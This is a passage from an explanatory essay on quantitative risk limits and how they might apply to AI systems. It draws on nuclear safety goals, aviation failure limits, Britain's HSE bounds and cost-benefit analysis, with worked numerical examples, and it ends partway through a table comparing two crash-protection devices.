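# Quantitative risk standards for AI systems: setting a limit, measuring against it, weighing its cost, and the objection that the risk cannot be quantified

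## What a quantitative risk standard is

A quantitative risk standard is a rule that states, as a number, the most risk that a technology may impose on people, and that obliges someone to show that the technology stays within it. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and flood defences have used such rules for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite one from American aviation: the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A figure like this is a risk limit, meaning the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a standard allows. (Writers on AI also use "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" for the same thing.)

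Researchers, regulators and AI companies now disagree about whether AI systems should have risk limits too. The disagreement covers both software with a narrow job, such as driving a car, and models that can do many kinds of task (general-purpose models), such as the large language models behind chatbots. Analysts can count crashes in the records of driving software, but the harms that people fear most from general-purpose models have not happened yet.

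### Risk as a list of scenarios

Before anyone can limit a risk, they have to say what it consists of. A definition that later writers on engineering, and now on AI, have taken over comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about the risk of a course of action, they argued, is to ask three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does go wrong, what are the consequences? An analyst answers by writing a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

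R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommended starting with a clear description of the scenario in which everything goes to plan.

Analysts usually condense the list. Kaplan and Garrick sorted its lines from the mildest damage to the worst, then added up the probabilities starting from the worst. The running total beside each line is the probability of suffering at least that much damage, and plotting the totals against damage gives a falling curve. Analysts can condense the list further by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the products, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …, which gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick advised against treating this figure as the risk, because it gives the same score to a small accident that happens often and a catastrophe that almost never happens, which are "clearly not the same thing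 at all". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly says that the figure may serve someone who cares about average losses but is not enough for someone who gives extra weight to the extremes.

### Hazard, capability and risk

Kaplan and Garrick call a source of danger a "hazard," though people often call it a "risk." They illustrate the difference with the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone crossing it in a rowboat and to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The risk is great in the rowboat but small on the liner, because the liner is a safeguard. According to Kaplan and Garrick, better safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

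Discussions of AI risk use a third term, capability, which means what a model can do. For example, a language model might be able to help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure for growing a virus. The hazard is that a person who wants to start an epidemic could get this expert help. The capability is how good the help is, which a tester can measure by giving the model laboratory problems and marking its answers. The risk is the probability that someone uses the help to start an epidemic within, say, a year, together with the number of people the epidemic would kill.

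Two companies could offer the same model and create very different risks if one lets anyone download it while the other screens users and blocks questions about dangerous viruses. The risk also depends on facts that no test of the model can supply, such as how many people would try to make a weapon and whether they could get the materials. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report, current models can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but how much this raises real-world risk remains substantially uncertain, given the practical barriers to making a weapon. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace the estimate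 itself, which must be expressed in units of harm and likelihood.

### The units of a limit

Analysts who agree on the list of scenarios can still turn it into a limit in many ways. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 measures, and four are enough to show how they differ.

Individual risk is the probability that the technology kills one particular person in a year. A limit on it protects people who live or work close to the danger, whose exposure would not show up in a national average. The result depends on which person the analyst picks. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes Dutch rules for chemical plants that use an average, unprotected person who stays in one spot all the time. *Risk Metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a related measure, the fatal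 accident rate, as the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. This makes it easier to compare activities that take up different amounts of people's time.

Expected loss, in deaths or money per year, is each listed scenario's yearly probability multiplied by its loss, summed over all the scenarios. It can grow while individual risk stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year of killing someone through a technical failure. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected loss is one death per century. With 10 million, it is 100 deaths a year, although no owner's risk has changed.

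Limits on large accidents apply to the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a line on the graph and requires the curve for the technology to stay below it:

frequency of accidents killing n or more people ≤ C / n^α

Here C is the frequency the regulator allows for accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the line falls. With α = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, so choosing α = 2 means judging a thousand deaths in one accident to be worse than a thousand deaths in separate accidents.

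A limit can also apply to the chance of a named event, without any count of deaths. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods. The barrier's specification put the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 per year. With such a limit, the analyst doesn't have to estimate how many people would drown. For AI, the named event could be someone acquiring a biological weapon. Since criminals and terrorists were dangerous before AI, a limit may also apply to uplift, the risk that using an AI model adds compared with doing without it. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

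The choice of unit matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a region of 20 million people, and every taxi uses the same software. Ordinary crashes kill eight people a year, one at a time. About once in 1,000 years, a faulty software update gets past the company's checks, reaches every taxi overnight and kills 1,000 people. The company could instead send each update to a few taxis first. A faulty update would then kill about 10 people before engineers stopped it, but improvements would also reach most taxis later, and ordinary crashes would kill 12 people a year. Expected deaths per year are 8 + 1,000/1,000 = 9 with overnight updates and 12 + 10/1,000, or about 12, with gradual ones. The limits below are also invented.

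| Unit | Limit | Overnight updates | Gradual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average resident's risk of death per year | 1 in a million | 0.45 in a million: pass | 0.6 in a million: pass |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 9: pass | 12: fail |
| Accidents killing 100 or more people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years: fail | none on the list: pass |
| A faulty update reaching taxis in service | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 1,000 years: pass | 1 in 1,000 years: pass |

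A regulator who limits expected deaths would approve overnight updates and forbid gradual ones. A regulator who limits large accidents would do the reverse. Both designs would meet the limit on individual risk and the limit on faulty updates, which counts an update that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills 10. The scenarios and arithmetic are the same in every case, but the results differ because whoever picks the unit is judging which deaths matter most. Koessler and colleagues observe that people who set acceptance criteria rarely make such judgements openly. Dutch flood engineers have proposed applying several kinds of limit and letting the strictest one govern, which would require the taxi company to find a third design.

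### What a limit needs around it

A working quantitative risk standard has four parts: a numerical limit, a method of measurement, a party who bears the burden of proof, and a consequence for failing. Without the other three parts, the limit is only a target that nobody is committed to meeting.

The method matters because people can change a figure without making anything safer. An inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point suggested limiting workers' average risk of death to 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE declined to make this a standard and kept it as a "managerial check", because the average depends on who is counted. An operator could lower the average by including workers who never go near radiation. The taxi company's figure for individual risk has the same weakness, since it spreads the deaths over 20 million residents, some of whom may never encounter a taxi. Dutch policy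 on hazardous plants ties its limits to a type of calculation, quantitative risk analysis, and defines the person at risk.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because then neither side can prove its case. A poorly understood system stays in use if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but stays out of use until it is better understood if the developer has to show that it is safe. British nuclear operators needed a licence from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which could decide solely on its view of the plant's safety. The greater the initial risk, the more rigorous the argument HSE requires that a company has reduced the risk far enough.

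The consequences of exceeding a limit range from losing a licence to having to explain why. In the Netherlands, an authority that lets a plant exceed the line for large accidents has to justify its decision, which is a mild consequence but more than a target carries. A law can also set a penalty without setting a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own published safety framework. However, the developer writes the framework, and what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

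Kaplan and Garrick had doubts about fixed limits of any kind. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for its benefits and refuses even a small one if a safer option brings the same benefits. This seems right when the same person bears the risk and enjoys the benefits. It fits regulated technologies less well, because the people who bear the risk are often not the same as the people who benefit. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby while others further away share the benefits. A limit on individual risk gives the people nearby the same protection however much everyone else gains.

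### Three kinds of not knowing

Any method of measurement has to produce probabilities, and how hard this is depends on what the analyst does not know. Paté-Cornell uses dice to illustrate the case where the probabilities are known. Someone who throws a fair die cannot say which face will come up, but knows that each has a probability of 1 in 6. Frequent accidents come close to this case. HSE, for example, could count the major fires in Britain each year and expect the trend to roughly continue.

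Now suppose that the die may be loaded and that nobody has thrown it. The six possible outcomes are the same, but the probability of each is unknown. If there is no way to assign probabilities to known outcomes, the situation is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Whether the loaded die qualifies is disputed. On Paté-Cornell's view it does not, because a probability can rest on all the available information, including expert judgement, and need not come from statistics. Kaplan and Garrick go further and hold that a shortage of data is exactly when probability is needed. They distinguish frequency, which one measures by repeating a trial, from probability, which expresses a state of confidence. On their account, giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. An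 analyst who does not know a frequency can spread probabilities over its possible values, and a wide spread means the analyst knows little.

The basket of coupons explains what such a number means, but it doesn't guarantee that two experts would arrive at the same one. Kaplan and Garrick reply that rational people with identical evidence must agree. Their claim is about ideal reasoners, and real experts may disagree even when they have read the same material.

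Events that nobody has thought of are a different problem, because there is no identified outcome to assign a probability to. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox wasn't risky, but other people had put a rattlesnake in it. Critics of early nuclear risk studies worried about accidents that were similarly missing from the studies' lists of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency like any other, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence here is that no unlisted accident has happened in all the years of operation so far.

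This is better than leaving the line out, but a clean record rules out only those surprises that would have been frequent. Kaplan makes the same point about laboratory animals. If a dose makes none of a hundred mice ill, the true rate of illness is probably not high, but the trial cannot distinguish one very low rate from another. A new technology has a short record, so the upper bound on the rate of surprises is loose. A clean record also cannot show how much damage the missing accident would do, which is the third of Kaplan and Garrick's questions. Garrick later acknowledged, in a paper published by IAPSAM, an association of risk analysts, that incompleteness is the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

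Most leading developers of general-purpose AI models rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies that have them. Critics ask for risk limits, either in place of these thresholds or alongside them. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found that none expressed the risk the developer would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Others, such as Budish (2021) in *AI's Risky Business*, regard numerical estimates of AI risk as "false certainty" and want societies to judge these risks qualitatively, through political and social dialogue.

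## How nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety set their limits

Nuclear engineers faced the same charge of false certainty in the 1970s, when they first estimated the probability of a major reactor accident.

### Estimating a reactor accident

American regulators had licensed reactors for two decades without such a number. In 1956 they told Congress that good design should reduce the probability of a dangerous accident to "an acceptable minimum", according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Nobody could estimate that probability, so engineers assumed severe hypothetical accidents and designed plants to withstand them. In 1972 the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed calculating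 the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and combining them into one estimate. The result was the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. Such an assessment means filling in a list of scenarios like Kaplan and Garrick's for a whole system.

The study combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree traces what could follow a mishap, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree traces the failure of one safety system back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

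In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling should then start, but it fails if its two pumps have no electricity or both break down. The pumps have no electricity if the grid connection is down (1 in 100) and the diesel generator also fails to start (1 in 50). Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down. Where a failure needs two faults together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where either fault is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small.

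- No electricity: 1/100 × 1/50 = 2 in 10,000
- Both pumps break down: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000
- Emergency cooling fails: 2 + 1 = 3 in 10,000

In the event tree, a broken pipe followed by failed cooling melts the core 1/1,000 × 3/10,000 times per year, or 3 times in 10 million years. If the containment building leaks in one melt out of ten, radioactive material escapes 3 times in 100 million years. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every initial mishap on the list and adds up the results.

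The weak point is the multiplication, which is valid only if the faults are independent. Suppose that one mechanic services both pumps and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the same wrong part in each. The probability of losing both pumps rises from 1 to 11 in 10,000, and melts become more than four times as frequent, though neither pump is noticeably less reliable than before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final study came out. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor.

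### The Lewis review

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said its accident probabilities could be off by roughly a factor of five either way. The executive summary compared the risk with more familiar ones. By its figures, an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteor killing that many.

The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In the 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues endorsed the method but found that the study greatly understated its error bounds, partly because nobody had a good way to quantify common-cause failures. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had no reason to think the estimated risk itself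 was too high or too low. According to an NRC press release, the reviewers also found that the study's executive summary had lent itself to misuse and that Rasmussen's team had evaded some cogent criticism.

A contractor's reply in defense of the industry, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but conceded that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The concession matters more to anyone who has to apply a limit. The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, with a factor of five either way, already runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000, so it is unclear whether the plant meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Wider error bars would make it even harder to tell.

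The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and throttled the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so Rasmussen's figure implied around a 2% chance of a melt by that point. One accident can't refute such an estimate. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error as greater risks than the giant pipe rupture that regulators had worried about most, and Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. On balance, the accident improved the method's reputation, though it made the estimate look optimistic.

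### The American safety goals

Within weeks of the accident, the NRC's expert committee on reactor safety recommended setting numerical goals, and in 1980 it drafted a trial set. The committee compared nuclear plants with coal plants, whose pollution was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours (slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year). It proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant for the same output, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident killing 1,000 people would have counted as about 4,000 deaths.

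Others started from the risks of everyday life and reached very different figures. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, a risk Starr thought people routinely accept, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed 1 in 100,000 for the person most exposed.

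After two public workshops, two drafts and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted its policy in August 1986. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks that its neighbours already face. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the two goals work out as follows:

- Early death in a reactor accident, for the average person within a mile of the plant: 0.1% × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year
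- Death from cancer caused by the plant, for the average person within ten miles: 0.1% × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million per year

The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern, but it did not hold that a larger addition would necessarily be significant. Both the percentage and the size of the circle around the plant are judgements. The drafts used a radius of 50 miles for cancer. A wide circle lowers the average risk by including people who are barely at risk. Like any limits on individual risk, the two goals do not depend on how many people live nearby. The NRC kept the comparison with coal only in qualitative form and dropped the extra weight for large accidents.

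Estimating deaths requires modeling weather, evacuation and radiation doses as well as the reactor. The NRC's staff wanted measures of the reactor itself, so they settled on a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and, later, a frequency of large early releases below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. "Early" means before the people nearby can evacuate. A plant that meets the second limit also meets the goal for early deaths, as long as such a release kills no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile.

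The NRC had earlier tried and failed to set a release limit. In its 1986 policy, it suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should have less than a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, but it did not define a large release. After several years of work on a definition, the staff concluded in 1993 that every one they had tried would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the NRC let them stop.

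In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain for these numbers to serve as licensing standards. Writers on AI sometimes wrongly describe them as legal requirements. Behrens and Özcan, for example, write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must demonstrate a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 and a large-release frequency below 1 in a million. A plant gets its licence by complying with ordinary regulations on design, equipment and operation, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for plants as a class. Most operators have nonetheless estimated their plants' risks, after the NRC asked each of them in 1988 to look for weaknesses. The numbers matter most when an operator asks to change a plant. If the plant's frequency of large early releases is already above 1 in 100,000, the operator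 should propose only changes that reduce it or leave it unchanged.

Reactor cores have melted at a higher rate than the core-damage figure. At least five power reactors have melted down worldwide in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one in every 4,000, though only the one at Three Mile Island was under American rules. Three of the others were at Fukushima in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami caused a site-wide common-cause failure by flooding the backup generators of several reactors at once.

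Fukushima also showed that the goals leave out the harm of displacement. Radiation killed nobody there in the short term, but well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes, a harm that limits on early death and cancer barely reflect. The NRC's staff had pointed to this gap after Chernobyl, and after Fukushima the expert committee supported exploring changes to the rules. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead. The goals also exclude sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its probability. NRC staff warned that because the goals are yearly averages, they can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as certain stages of maintenance (NRC, 1998).

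### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

As of August 2025, the NRC had not amended its 1986 policy. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to keep safety assessments focused on realistic risks. So far, the reforms have changed what applicants can do with a risk estimate more than they have changed the limits.

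Part 53, a new optional licensing route for reactors, took effect in April 2026. Applicants have to show an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive risk metrics that the NRC accepts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), a briefing from the law firm K&L Gates, adds that applicants propose the metrics and objectives themselves, and that risk assessment becomes central, whereas under the older routes it largely complemented other evidence. The new route gives risk numbers a larger role in licensing than they have ever had. It also gives applicants the first say over the unit of measurement, the choice that decided which of the two taxi designs passed.

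In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Operators could use quantitative risk results to show that a change to a plant raises risk no more than minimally. Developers could build in more densely populated areas if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justified it. That comparison would have to account for how many people live nearby, which the 1986 goals don't. A companion proposal would remove the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the exposure limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). If the NRC adopts it, operators will have less reason to reduce exposure below the limits, so the exact limits will matter more.

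Two later changes affect where the evidence comes from and who checks it. A final NRC rule from October 2026 lets applicants support a commercial licence with test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify the differences between the two designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). In November the NRC announced that it would limit its expert committee, which drafted the first goals, to novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) gives faster licensing as a reason.

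### One in a billion

Aviation regulators took their best-known limit from accident records, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its guidance on the design of large aircraft. Serious accidents from operational and aircraft-related causes had been happening about once per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse.

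That total was awkward to enforce, because nobody could say whether a design met it until someone had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore divided it up. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

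EASA concedes that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the intended accident rate.

To show compliance, a manufacturer lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and grades them by their worst effect. Engineers then use fault trees and the service records of components to estimate how often each failure will occur. Whatever the estimate, no single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophic failure. The grade also determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved. The last column of the table gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

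| Grade of failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 |

Engineers don't assign the software itself a probability of failure. They can estimate one for a metal part by counting how often similar parts have worn out and broken. Errors in a program are there from the first day rather than developing through wear, and every copy fails in the same way when it receives the inputs that expose them. The failure rate is the rate at which those inputs occur, and nobody can list them in advance for a sizeable program. Testing can't practically measure the rate either, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a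 billion hours.

DO-178C therefore prescribes work instead of a numerical failure rate. Suppose a program pushes the aircraft's nose down when three conditions are true: the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level A, testers must show that changing each condition alone changes what the program does. They must also trace every line of code to a requirement, and people other than the programmers must check much of the work. These checks catch many programming errors, but nobody has shown that they produce a failure rate of one in a billion, and they cannot catch an error in the requirements.

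### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down in just those three circumstances. Boeing had to grade how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Its engineers graded the failure "major" in normal flight because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unwanted activations in a simulator but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause one, or the other alarms it would set off.

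The assumption about pilots loosened the limit by a factor of 10,000, from 1 in a billion per hour to 1 in 100,000 per hour. It also removed the ban on single faults, and Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. That sensor gave false readings on a flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to work out what was wrong. The two crashes killed 346 people.

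The software had done what its specification required, so more rigorous programming would not have saved anyone. A more careful fault tree would not have helped either, because the mistake was in the grade, which was set before the calculation. Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to a congressional investigation, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

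Exceeding the limit also had no automatic consequence. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

### Britain's two bounds

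Britain's general risk limits grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it regarded as tolerable. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the same scheme to all the industries HSE regulated in 2001.

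The scheme has two bounds. A risk above the upper bound is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless the circumstances are exceptional. A risk below the lower bound is broadly acceptable, and HSE will not usually ask the operator to reduce it further. Between the two bounds, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

The upper bound for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, roughly what people in the most dangerous occupations faced when HSE chose it. The upper bound for members of the public is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, because they have not chosen the risk and earn nothing from it. That was close to the average person's chance of dying on the roads. The lower bound for both groups is 1 in a million, which is small compared with the risks of ordinary life. HSE added a figure for large accidents, based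 on its studies of the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. An accident killing 50 or more people at one site should happen no more often than once in 5,000 years.

The upper bounds seldom affect decisions. According to HSE's 2001 figures, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 9,000 in coal mining and related extraction and 1 in 17,000 in construction, both far below the bound for workers. Nearly all practical decisions concern risks in the middle zone, where there is no numerical limit to meet. Behrens and Özcan describe how nuclear operators submit a safety case, a document that sets out every potential hazard and argues that they have reduced the risks far enough. The regulator judges each case individually.

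A safety case is useful only if the people preparing it try to find out what is wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence followed the same principle of reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable, and it had a recent safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Almost everyone involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

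### How the limits came about

Accidents pushed regulators to adopt several of these limits, though the idea had usually been proposed earlier. F. R. Farmer of Britain's atomic energy authority proposed a numerical criterion for reactors in 1967, and American regulatory staff suggested a limit of 1 in a million per year for serious accidents in 1973. The NRC began work on a policy only after Three Mile Island, and took seven years to complete it. Behrens and Özcan find the same order of events in American dam safety, where Congress passed a law in 1978 after a series of failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. Britain's bounds are a partial exception, because a public inquiry prompted them before the plant in question existed.

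In each case the people setting the limit compared it with existing risks, but this still left them a lot of freedom. HSE tolerates a risk to workers 2,000 times the NRC's goal for early deaths among people living near a reactor. The risk to airline passengers falls between the two. Someone who flies 50 hours a year in an aircraft that just meets the overall target for system failures, one fatal accident per 10 million hours, runs a yearly risk of about 5 in a million. Some of this spread has a rationale, since workers are paid and passengers choose to fly. But Starr and the NRC both considered people living near nuclear plants and started from everyday risks, and Starr's upper bound was still 200 times the NRC's goal.

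This freedom makes it important who chooses the limit. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, and they cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. The history supports them only in part. The NRC held workshops, published drafts and took public comments, but aviation's one-in-a-billion limit rests on an arbitrary number that specialists picked for convenience.

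Only the British bound for workers is easy to check afterwards, because HSE can count the deaths. An industry with 10,000 workers exactly at the bound would have about ten a year. No test or operating record has demonstrated that a particular reactor or aircraft system meets its limit. Engineers use these limits mainly as design targets, to find the weakest part of a system and decide where it needs a second pump or sensor.

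## How cost-benefit analysis decides how much safety to buy

Regulators use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether an additional safety measure is worth its price. They express the harm the measure prevents and the cost of the measure in the same unit, usually money, and compare the two. An engineer can use a risk limit to judge whether a plant is safe enough to run, but the limit doesn't show whether one more pump would be worth buying.

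### The steps of an analysis

An analyst starts with a baseline, which is a forecast of what will happen without a new rule. Some companies may adopt the measure anyway, so the analyst should count only the difference the rule makes. The analyst then lists the options, including weaker and stronger versions of the measure, and estimates how much harm each would prevent by estimating the risk with and without it.

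Next, the analyst multiplies the harm prevented by a value per unit of harm. Costs often come at the start and benefits years later, so the analyst converts both to their value today, which economists call discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $103 next year counts as $100 now. Finally, the analyst subtracts each option's costs from its benefits to see which option has the largest net benefit.

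### The value of a statistical life

When the harm is death, the value per unit is the value of a statistical life, the sum used in policy to value preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year for $1,420 in extra pay, on average one of them will die as a result. Together they receive 10,000 × $1,420 = $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example, although no individual worker has agreed to die for that sum.

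To find such payments, economists compare wages in jobs with different death rates, adjusting for education, experience and other influences on pay. They can also study purchases. A car buyer who pays $300 for a feature that lowers the chance of dying by 1 in 50,000 implicitly values a life at $15 million. Both methods assume that people know the risks and have a real choice. If workers underestimate a danger or have no other job offer, the value of a life estimated from their pay will be too low.

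The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently values preventing a death at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has used the same method since 2013 and adjusts the result for prices and real incomes, so the figure rises as Americans get richer. Other agencies set their own figures.

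Some economists prefer to value years of life rather than lives. W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University estimates from labour-market data that one year is worth $600,000 to $800,000, according to the abstract reproduced in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026). At $700,000 a year and a discount rate of 3%, preventing a death would be worth about $16 million if the person had 40 years left and about $6 million if they had ten. Valuing years rather than lives therefore affects how much protection old people get. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission also gave extra weight to the young in its 2024 guidance, which doubled the value of preventing a child's death. A commission notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites critics of that guidance, including Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for it.

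### An example with two devices

Suppose a government is considering a crash-protection device for the vans of 1 million delivery drivers. Each driver has a 10 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, so 100 deaths are expected a year without the device. A basic device costs $1,000 per van and cuts the risk to 8.5 in 100,000. A full device costs $2,200 per van and cuts it to 8 in 100,000. Both last ten years.

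The full device prevents 20 deaths a year, worth 20 × $14.2 million = $284 million. Ten years of this benefit, discounted at 3%, are worth

284/1.03 + 284/1.03² + … + 284/1.03¹⁰ = $2,423 million

The table gives the results for both devices, in billions of dollars, at two discount rates.

| | Basic device | Full device | Step from basic to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 15 | 20 | 5 |
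| Cost | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| Benefit at 3% | 1.82 | 2.42 | 0.61 |
| Benefit minus cost at 3% | +0.82 | +0.22 | −0.59 |
| Benefit at 7% | 1.50 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| Benefit minus cost at 7% | +0.50 | −0.21 | −0.70 |

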